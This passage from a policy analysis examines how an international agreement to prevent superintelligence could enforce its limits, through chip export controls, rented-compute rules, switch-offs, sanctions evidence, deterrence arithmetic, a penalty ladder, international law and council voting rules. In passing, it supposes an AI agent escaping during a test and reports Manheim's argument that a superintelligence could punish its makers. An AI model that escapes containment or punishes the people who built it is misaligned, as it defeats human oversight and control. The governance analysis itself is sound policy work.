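The Chinese government then held up many of the deliveries. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wanted its companies to use domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the previous quarter. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

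The United States never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, but Chinese developers seem to have used them anyway. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that also suggest Blackwell chips were used. Such patterns can indicate the type of chip but not its location. The companies may have smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad, and renting seemed to be legal until recently.

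It is hard to say how well the controls worked, but they clearly did not stop Chinese companies from training new models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or less than 6%. That is a small share for the second-largest AI power. However, the count may miss smuggled chips, and it does not show how many more chips China would have bought in an open market. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers down, which would be a useful result if a penalty were meant to buy time, but a poor one if it were meant to stop a particular training run.

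### Rented computing power

A company that cannot buy chips can still rent computing time on chips owned by others. From October 2023, American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power to such an entity counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports.

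On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. If a data centre starts serving such a customer after the chips are delivered, its operator has to apply for permission. Data centres already serving such customers had 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

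The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the arithmetic above, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. The rule was not written for the MIRI draft's limits, which would need a much lower threshold. Because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, a customer could try to stay under it by renting smaller amounts from unconnected operators. A customer could also try to hide behind a front company. BIS expects exporters to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, and the Commerce Department said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

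Unlike a ban on new chips, cutting off rented computing power takes away capacity that the violator is already using. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". It may cost the supplier little while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, but Kress said it would not affect the company's revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China promised unspecified countermeasures.

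The legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. If courts found that existing law did not cover the service, the restriction could fail in the middle of a case. An agreement should therefore require every party to pass the necessary laws when it joins, including laws that give it power over data centres its companies run abroad.

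Scher and colleagues would at first let non-parties keep renting computing power, because the chips would be in a party's territory, where inspectors could check whether anyone used them for a forbidden run. Their proposal keeps a ban on remote access in reserve as a stronger measure.

### Switching chips off

Article VII of the MIRI draft covers chips a state already has. Parties must accept continuous checks on how their large clusters are used, by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the technical staff conclude that these methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips "must be powered off", and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off.

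A state that turns inspectors away from a data centre cannot use the data centre until it lets them back in. This needs no penalty vote, because the staff do not have to prove a breach or find anyone guilty. Under ordinary approval, delay and missing evidence protect the accused state, but here it would lose computing power every day they continued.

The rule has two weaknesses as drafted. Article III gives every Executive Council member a veto over the technical staff's decisions, and a member could argue that this includes the assessment that triggers the switch-off. The text should exclude that assessment from the veto. The rule also relies on the host state to turn the power off, so a government that has decided to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and leave the machines running.

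Remote deactivation would solve this, but the devices it requires are not ready. Article VII allows for devices on chips that let the Executive Council disable the chips if it cannot verify compliance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they think current versions probably have flaws that chip owners could exploit.

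A related idea is offline licensing, where the chip's own software stops it from working without a valid licence. If licences expired every few months, a violator's chips would stop unless the council renewed them. But an innocent member's chips would also stop if the council failed to agree on a renewal. Governments might reasonably refuse to run hospitals or air defences on hardware that a foreign committee can turn off, and some would speed up work on their own chips. Licensing only the large clusters used for training would weaken that objection.

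### Closing markets to uncertified countries

An import ban on all of a country's AI services targets the violator's income, as does the European Commission's power under the AI Act to restrict a single model. The ban does not affect the models themselves, and resellers may sell the services under another name. But middle powers like the idea because any country with a large market can impose a ban, even if it doesn't make chips.

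*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standing system of import bans. An International AI Organization would audit whether each country has adopted and enforces common safety rules, and certify the country as a whole. Participating states would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

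These proposals borrow from aviation and shipping, where an international body makes the finding and national authorities apply the penalty under their own laws. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries but cannot ground their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country does not meet ICAO's standards. Ports can likewise detain ships from countries that fail maritime rules.

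Trager and colleagues add the option of making trade bans automatic. To keep its certificate, a country would have to write into its own law a ban on trade with any country that lost certification. A state that refused to enforce the ban would put its own certificate at risk. Governments would then have to act together to stop the penalty rather than to impose it. The political fight would move to the decision on certification, which governments friendly to the violator would try to block, so that decision would need its own voting rule.

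Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol is the main precedent for such trade bans. Parties had to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They later extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the Protocol's limits anyway. The Protocol's list of penalties also includes suspending a party's trade rights, which would leave it in much the same position as a non-party.

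The ozone parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A similar ban on goods that "embody" AI would be even less feasible, because no customs officer can tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. A ban on AI services and on products that run a model would be much easier to enforce than one on everything a model helped to make.

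Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, leaving out systems built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The penalty could still reach a government's secret project if it applied to the whole country's trade, but only if the agreement treated that project as a reason to withdraw certification.

Belfield proposes a narrower version that covers only chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. Customs officers would find this easier to apply, since chip shipments are visible and there are few exporters.

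### Access to leading models

Developers can close a violator's accounts for any model that runs only on the developers' own servers. This penalty may matter more as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, since a government that uses foreign models to write its training code would lose access to them. The violator can respond by opening accounts through companies abroad.

It is too late to withdraw access to many models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have openly released the weights of many of them. The draft limits how much further anyone may train those open models but does not try to stop people from using them.

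In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of unreleased models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that BIS would deny licences by default for every destination except 19 listed ones, mostly close allies. BIS never enforced the wider framework containing this rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so the rule provides no evidence of how well such a denial works. Drafters could still use it as a model for a list of destinations from which a council could remove a violator.

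### Chips that nobody can find

All the hardware penalties depend on somebody knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten examine when that stops being true. They divide chip control into watching the known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. For each, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run, or a similar measure, at which a policy stops working.

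They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. New chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can check known chips one by one, but the smaller a data centre is, the harder it is to tell apart from an ordinary building. The table combines their descriptions with running times calculated from Scher and colleagues' figures.

| Size in H100 equivalents | What an outsider could see | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
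|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | About 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

Satellites can reliably find facilities of around 10,000 H100 equivalents and above, if nobody is hiding them. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100 equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Their satellite detection threshold rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state conceals its facilities, they say, nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. They estimate that around a million chips have no traceable owner.

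At the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could complete a forbidden run in a container that no satellite would notice. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would suit the detection methods better, because 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach it. But it would not stay suitable for long, because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. This decline is a large part of their case for restricting research into better algorithms.

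Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but not what should follow it. Their analysis still matters for penalties, because a switch-off order applies only to chips that inspectors know about, and a ban on new chips doesn't affect a hidden stock. If an agreement relies on either penalty, inspectors should do most of their searching at the start, when parties make their first declarations. After that, few chips can go missing if the tracking of new chips works.

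### States with chips of their own

The strongest objection to chip penalties is that they would have the least effect on the most important targets, because a state that designs and makes its own chips loses little when others refuse to sell to it.

No state currently makes everything needed for advanced AI chips. The United States designs the leading chips but depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch lithography machines and mostly Korean memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle stop American developers from expanding by withholding these supplies, but the threat is weak because the United States protects Taiwan and South Korea militarily and is a treaty ally of the Netherlands.

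China has a domestic supply chain that Scher and colleagues call "emerging" and that already produces some notable AI chips. There is also less left to withhold from a country already under sanctions, as with Burma in Hathaway and Shapiro's account. Article VI would change this, because China would join with a presumption of approval for its chip purchases and the United States would have to drop most of its present controls. The penalty for a breach would then be the return of those controls, so the United States would first have to give up the advantage they provide.

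It is unclear how much the threat would influence Beijing. Chinese companies wanted far more chips than the United States approved, but their government held 600,000 of them at the border. It seems to value independence from American suppliers more than a quick gain in computing power, at least when the chips are two generations old. Another cutoff would reinforce that preference. Because every embargo also gives the target another reason to invest in its own factories, a council could probably use this penalty effectively against China only once or twice.

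Scher and colleagues would slow that process by restricting research on better AI chips and how to manufacture them, and by letting the council cap annual chip production. Both measures would keep the penalty effective for longer, but they would also preserve the current gap between Chinese and Taiwanese chip factories, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return.

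## Matching the penalty to the breach

If a council can cut a country like China off from foreign chips only once or twice, it has to save that penalty for breaches that justify it. How large a penalty must be depends on four quantities, and the voting rule changes only one of them.

Let *d* be the chance that the agreement's staff detect a breach, *s* the chance that the council then imposes the penalty, *L* the loss to the violator and *G* its gain from the breach. A government that compares the expected loss with the gain will comply if

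*d* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

The formulas for fines and suspensions combined *d* and *s* into a single chance, *p*. Separating them here helps because a better voting rule raises *s* but not the other three.

Suppose *d* is 0.6, *L* is $250 billion and *G* is $100 billion. Then *d* × *L* is $150 billion, and *s* must exceed 100/150, or about 0.67. A council that penalises half of proven breaches will not deter this government, but one that penalises three quarters will. Default approval could raise the share from one half to three quarters.

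If *G* is 200, *s* would have to exceed 1.33, which is impossible for a probability. No voting rule could deter the breach, even if the council imposed the penalty every time. The drafters would have to raise *d* above 0.8 with better inspections, raise *L* above 333 with harsher penalties, or reduce the gain.

Reducing the gain may be the easiest of these. The condition assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when the council punishes it. If the penalty also stops the training run or seals the model in time, the violator gains only when it escapes punishment, and the condition becomes

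*d* × *s* × (*L* + *G*) > *G*.

With *G* at 200 and the other figures unchanged, *s* must exceed 200/(0.6 × 450), or about 0.74. The same council can deter the same breach without a harsher penalty only if it acts before the violator has used the model.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure *d* precisely because nobody knows how many breaches stay hidden. Governments also don't calculate this neatly. The condition still helps negotiators see when an argument about votes is really about weak inspections or weak penalties.

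### When the gain has no clear limit

Some governments may expect superintelligence to give them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist them. No loss of trade would outweigh such a lead. Even if the penalty removes the gain, *d* × *s* has to exceed *G*/(*L* + *G*). With *L* at 250, that is 0.44 for a gain of 200, 0.80 for a gain of 1,000 and 0.98 for a gain of 10,000. For very large gains, the agreement would have to catch and stop nearly every forbidden run, and the size of the penalty would hardly matter.

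Whether the gain would be so large is disputed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, collects arguments on both sides. One argument against a large gain is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, since a system outside human control could harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

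That danger should be counted in *G*. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance of a victory worth 1,000 and a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it 1,000. Its expected gain is 200 − 100, or 100. If it ignores the disaster, it will expect to gain 200. On the figures above, no voting rule can deter a government that expects 200, but a fairly reliable council can deter it if it is persuaded that the risk is real and expects only 100.

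Such persuasion would have to overcome strong commercial ambitions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also reports, citing the think tank American Enterprise Institute, that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in September 2025 to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

The gain also depends on what a government expects its rivals to do. Some scholars describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which every state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it thinks the others will. If they are right, good inspections raise *d* and also lower *G*, because a government that can see its rivals complying has less reason to cheat.

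Drafters will have to redo these estimates as the technology changes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would lower both *d* and *L*.

### How often sanctions work

The largest body of evidence on *L* comes from economic sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 cases and scored each from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the sanctioning country achieved its goal and how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. A partial result to which sanctions contributed substantially therefore passed (3 × 3), while a fully achieved goal to which they contributed little failed (4 × 2).

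They found that sanctions succeeded about a third of the time. Their earlier edition had found a similar rate, with 40 successes in 115 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others, and he saw no sign in another eight that the target had made the concessions demanded. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and three as unclear. *The Sanctions Dud*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises the dispute.

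Much of the disagreement is about cases in which a country uses sanctions and force together. Hufbauer and his colleagues credit sanctions with part of the success, whereas Pape credits only the force. If Pape is right, trade penalties in an AI agreement may have little effect on a determined government unless it also fears something worse.

The goal matters as well. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases where the goal was a modest change of policy, but only about a fifth of those where it was to stop a military adventure. Getting a government to correct its chip declaration is probably closer to the first kind of case, and getting it to abandon a secret military AI project closer to the second. The type of sanction may matter too. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional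 trade and financial sanctions but only about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on selling luxury goods.

These averages are a rough guide at best. In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott, a co-author of the 2007 edition, warns that the cases differ so much that it is difficult to generalise from them. Some sanctions were also never meant to change the target's policy. An essay on Cato Unbound cites President Reagan's symbolic measures after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, saying that they may have satisfied public outrage but that few informed officials expected them to change Soviet policy.

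A success rate of one third also does not mean that *s* is one third. The studies measure how often a government under sanctions reversed something it had already done. A treaty penalty is meant to deter a breach, and a government that complies out of fear of sanctions does not appear in a list of imposed sanctions.

### Threats

Game theorists expect many of the best results to come before anyone imposes a sanction. A government that would give in to a sanction does better to give in to the threat, because it then avoids the harm. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on governments that doubt the threat or have decided to endure the harm. As a result, studies of imposed sanctions include too many stubborn targets and make sanctions look less effective than they are.

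The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database records threats as well as imposed measures. Statistical work has found differences between threats and imposed sanctions that suggest this kind of selection. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because governments often make threats in private.

This is the most encouraging part of the research for an AI agreement, because a penalty agreed in advance, which the violator's friends cannot easily block, is a more believable threat than one a council has to invent after the breach. But a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret project is likely to be one of the stubborn ones. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, recall that when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, many economists expected sanctions to drive it out within a year, while many political scientists doubted that sanctions could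 move a leader who thought the stakes worth a war. By 2022, both groups agreed that sanctions would hurt Russia but would not make it leave Ukraine.

### What the newest data add

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the most comprehensive list of sanctions, and its fifth release covers 1,794 cases from 1950 to 2025. It records the outcome for each objective as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still ongoing. Earlier work with the data found that about a third of sanctions succeeded. The database does not record threats, so it cannot show how often fear of sanctions prevented a breach.

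The most useful evidence for drafters in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) concerns leaks in sanctions. The paper combines the database's fourth release with trade figures up to 2023 to estimate how much countries would have traded with Russia without the sanctions of 2022 and 2023. Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24% relative to its trade with the others. American and Canadian sanctions had the strongest effect and British and Japanese ones the weakest. Effects varied widely even within the EU, whose members had all adopted the same measures.

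Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey became easier over the same period, by more than the usual shift to new partners would explain. Yalcin and colleagues think this may have offset Russia's losses and could even have left it better off, though they advise caution about the estimates. A chip embargo should be harder to get around, because advanced chips have far fewer suppliers than most of the goods Russia buys. Restrictions on rented computing power and AI services would probably be easier to get around, because a customer can buy them through a company in any country that doesn't take part.

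The data also limit how far drafters can rely on past sanctions. Complete trade embargoes affected about 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1% since 2003, according to Felbermayr and colleagues, so there is little recent experience with the harshest measure. The United States has imposed almost half of the sanctions in force in most years, so parties penalising it would have to act without the country that usually leads such efforts.

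### Three approaches to escalation

A penalty ladder lists penalties from mild to severe, with the breach that triggers each. A group that wants middle powers to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers has proposed one. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders from the start. If a country pursued dangerous research outside the inspection system, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies entirely.

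Each step would follow from a published red line, and all members would act together. A government could see in advance what consequences each further step would bring, and it would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. The published schedule should also raise *s*, since members would have agreed on the penalty before they knew who the violator was.

Critics of the proposal replied that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses. This is again the problem of an unlimited *G*. The critics also expected the United States to pressure members one at a time. One defender agreed that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that break ranks. Such penalties might hold the coalition together but could also discourage countries from joining.

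Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring, making the violator give up hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The draft does not say which response suits which violation, so the members would have to negotiate the penalty in every case, probably under pressure from the accused.

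Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, parties must first try other measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end when the threat does. The acting state must publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

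Article XII lets a single party act without a prior Council vote, so the draft's harshest measure is the only one that the violator's allies cannot block. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise the acting party under Article XI if it went too far. Such a review would be difficult if the acting party were the United States or China, the Council's two founding members.

The middle-powers proposal also allows force as the final step, because it would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. The main objection to both is that a strike on the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the agreement should help prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that writing the rule down strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. In their draft, they also ask parties not to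 treat a justified action as a provocation, but a government is unlikely to feel bound by that after its data centre has been bombed.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls for a public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. The condition above requires an even larger loss, because a violator may escape the penalty. If *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.67, the loss has to be about 2.5 times the gain.

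Manheim argues that the future superintelligence itself could impose the penalty. A friendly system would know, perhaps from its training data, that people had widely condemned treachery, and it could punish its makers for cheating or refuse to reward them. He adds that if the system did not care about such norms, its makers would be foolish to build it. The threat would deter only a violator that believes its system would put a public norm above its makers, and Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally.

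### A sample ladder

The sample ladder below has four steps, none of which involves force. The gains and detection chances are invented, and *s* is 0.8 throughout. The last column gives the smallest *L* that satisfies the first deterrence condition.

| Breach | Penalty | When it ends | *G* | *d* | Smallest *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A party declares chips late, without trying to hide them | Published finding, monthly reports, fine on the developer responsible | When inspectors have confirmed the count | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
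| 2. A party knowingly leaves a data centre undeclared | No new AI chips, no supervised compute | After six months of extra inspections | 10 | 0.7 | 18 |
| 3. A party shuts inspectors out | All of step 2, the site switched off, no rented computing power abroad, loss of vote | When inspectors have returned and accounted for the chips | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| 4. A party conceals a prohibited training run | All of step 3, import ban on its AI services, no servicing of chipmaking machines, surrender of the model and the chips used | At least three years after the surrender | 100 | 0.6 | 208 |

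The gain at step 4 is 100 times the gain at step 1, but the loss is about 150 times as large because a concealed run is harder to detect. Shutting inspectors out is easy to detect, so a moderate loss is enough to deter it.

The gaps between the steps also matter, because if a hidden data centre led to the same penalty as a forbidden training run, a government that already had the data centre would lose nothing more by starting the run. The council should begin at the step that matches the breach, without working through the milder ones first. A party that missed its deadline for correcting a breach would move up a step, and one that reported its own breach before inspectors found it would move down. A party that admitted to a forbidden run should still have to surrender the model.

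The ladder also needs rules for breaches nobody planned. If an AI agent escapes during a test and the developer reports it at once, step 1 is enough, unless the government helped hide an earlier escape. A training run that was lawful when it began but exceeds a newly lowered threshold should also fall under step 1 if the developer pauses it and asks for permission. If the developer continues in secret, the case belongs at step 4.

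A chip ban harms a country with its own chip factories much less than it harms an importer. The agreement should therefore let the council choose from several penalties at each step, with a fixed minimum so that a powerful member cannot negotiate its penalty down to a warning.

### What international law allows

The simplest penalties are acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful, such as ending voluntary aid or refusing visas. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *The Countermeasures of Others*, note that broad categories of sanctions, including certain economic measures, probably breach no duty to the target. If no treaty obliges a country to sell AI chips to another, it can stop selling them.

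A countermeasure goes further, in that the injured state breaks one of its own obligations to the violator, which the law excuses because the violator broke the law first. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, and states broadly accept them. A countermeasure must respond to an actual breach, aim to bring the violator back into compliance, and be temporary, reversible and proportionate. Before acting, the injured state must ask the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can skip the notice in urgent cases. It may not use force or violate basic human rights.

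Proportionality conflicts with the deterrence condition. Under the Commission's rules, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and the seriousness of the breach, while deterrence requires a loss larger than the violator's expected gain. If inspectors stop a secret training run before it harms anyone, a proportionate countermeasure might be small, even if the violator hoped to gain hundreds of billions of dollars. Permanent measures, such as deleting a model, would also fail the reversibility test.

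Drafters can largely avoid the need to justify penalties as countermeasures by writing them into the agreement, because a state that joins accepts them in advance. This is the best legal argument for a detailed ladder of penalties. Article XI of the MIRI draft provides for the surrender of hardware but only lets the Council "call for sanctions", so each party would still need a lawful basis for any sanctions it imposed.

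The Commission left open whether a state can take countermeasures over a breach that did not injure it. But it accepted that some breaches injure every party to a treaty because they change every party's position, and its usual example is disarmament. An AI limit is similar, since each party holds back on the understanding that the others will too. The agreement should state explicitly that a breach of its main limits injures all parties.

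Without that sentence, joint action would have a weaker legal basis. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that states with their own right to respond may coordinate, act together or help one another. If a state has no such right, it is unclear whether it may assist an injured state, and there is currently no legal basis for it to take countermeasures on the injured state's behalf. Suppose a violation legally injured only Kenya. Kenya has no chipmaking machines to withhold, and the Netherlands, which does, could not break its own obligations to the violator on Kenya's behalf.

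Smaller countries may be wary of countermeasures in any form. During the Commission's work in 1992, Brazil objected that countermeasures increase inequality between states, because powerful countries can use them while weak ones are mostly their targets. A council decision would reduce that worry if it also limited what the strongest members could do on their own.

World Trade Organization rules are a separate obstacle because they generally forbid import and export bans. They make an exception for action that a member considers necessary for its essential security, including in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the exception for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States, which insists that each country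 judges its own security, appealed to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling has no effect.

A concealed attempt to build superintelligence would probably fit the exception much better than a late chip declaration. Parties could promise not to bring WTO cases against each other's penalties. For trade with outsiders, they could ask the WTO for a waiver, as the Kimberley Process countries did in 2003 when they agreed to trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out diamonds that funded wars. A waiver needs broad support among WTO members, so it is worth seeking before the first case.

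### States outside the agreement

Most of these arrangements depend on a state's consent. A non-party has not accepted the treaty, so it does not break the treaty by training a forbidden model, and the parties cannot take countermeasures on that ground. The non-party also has no vote or membership benefits to lose. The parties can still use retorsion and whatever trade restrictions WTO rules allow.

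MIRI describes several ways a state outside the agreement could undermine it. The state could hire researchers who no longer want to work under the restrictions, or host secret projects for parties. Its companies could undercut competitors that pay for compliance. Monitoring even a harmless non-party costs money, and the expense would burden small members most.

MIRI would offer states outside the agreement supervised compute and help with costs if they joined, and would put pressure on those that stayed out by banning imports and restricting their access to chips. Its draft also forbids people and companies in member states to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Because that rule binds only a member's own citizens and companies, it does not require the consent of states outside the agreement. It would not stop a country that already had its own chips and researchers.

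Withdrawal creates a similar problem. Article XV of the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to do either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN Security Council sanctions. The Security Council can bind states that never joined an AI agreement, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

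## Writing the voting rule: approval unless a majority objects

An AI agreement's council does not have to copy the Security Council's veto. In the condition *d* × *s* × *L* > *G*, *s* is the chance that the council penalises a breach once inspectors have detected it. The voting rule largely determines *s*, so drafters can set it almost anywhere between zero and one.

### Six rules

Suppose fifteen council members, not including the accused, each have one vote on a penalty. Seven vote for it, four vote against it and four abstain.

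| Rule | When the penalty takes effect | Fewest members who can stop it | Result of this vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all 15 vote for it | 1 | Fails |
| Ordinary approval by qualified majority | If at least 10 vote for it | 6 | Fails |
| Default approval with qualified-majority objection | Unless at least 10 object by the deadline | 10 | Takes effect |
| Default approval with simple-majority objection | Unless at least 8 object by the deadline | 8 | Takes effect |
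| Negative consensus | Unless all 15 object | 15 | Takes effect |
| Fully automatic penalty | As soon as the secretariat confirms the breach | Nobody, since there is no vote | Takes effect |

Many organisations replace strict unanimity with consensus, which usually means that nobody objects, so an abstention does not block the decision. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, writing for the World Economic Forum (2015), recommend such a rule, "unanimity with constructive abstention", and report that it did better than plain unanimity in their laboratory experiments. It would not help much against a violator with allies, because a single ally could still block a penalty by objecting.

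Under negative consensus, one member's support is enough to impose the penalty. If the penalty is fully automatic, the council has no vote, so allies of the accused will try to influence the secretariat's finding instead.

No published AI proposal is known to apply default approval to penalties. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post announcing a review by Scholefield and colleagues, does not list voting on penalties among the topics on which the review compares proposals, which include risk thresholds, auditing and incentives. Drafters who want the rule would be borrowing it from other fields. *A Comparative Analysis of Reverse Majority Voting* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) compares its use in three of them: trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, EU duties on unfairly cheap imports, and EU budget rules.

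Two draft AI agreements, however, do treat silence as consent. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council acts by consensus, but decisions of the technical staff stand unless a council member vetoes them. Under Article XIV of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an amendment recommended by the Executive Council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. In both cases, one objection is enough to block. To use these rules for penalties, drafters would mainly have to raise the number of objections needed from one to a majority.

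### Who has to find the votes

Under ordinary approval, the seven supporters need three of the four abstainers to join them. Each abstainer can ask for something in return, such as a shorter penalty or an exemption for its own exporters. The accused can block the penalty by persuading two of the four to keep abstaining. Under default approval, if blocking the penalty takes ten objections, the accused has four and must win over all the abstainers and two governments that now favour the penalty. If eight objections are enough, it still needs all four abstainers.

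If blocking a penalty takes ten objections, default approval gives the same result as a rule that requires only six votes and counts every abstention as a vote in favour. Default approval helps a government that believes the accused is guilty but depends on the accused for trade. That government can stay silent, let the penalty take effect, and truthfully tell the accused that it did not vote for the penalty.

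Seng and Biesenbender's *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis* (2012) calculates how many countries it would take to block a sanction in the euro area, which then had 17 members. The accused member could not vote, so the paper ranks the other 16 from most lenient to strictest. Under ordinary approval, the two largest members could block a sanction if they were the most lenient. Under reverse majority voting, blocking one would take at least eight members, and as many as fifteen if the smallest were the most lenient. The range is wide because those votes were weighted and the majority also had to represent 62% of the population.

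### Right and wrong penalties

Probability theory can show how many justified penalties each rule lets through, and how many mistaken ones. Let *a* be the chance that a member votes for a penalty and *b* the chance that it objects, and assume that all *n* members decide independently. If ordinary approval requires *q* votes, the chance that the penalty takes effect is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *a*ᵏ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *q* to *n*.

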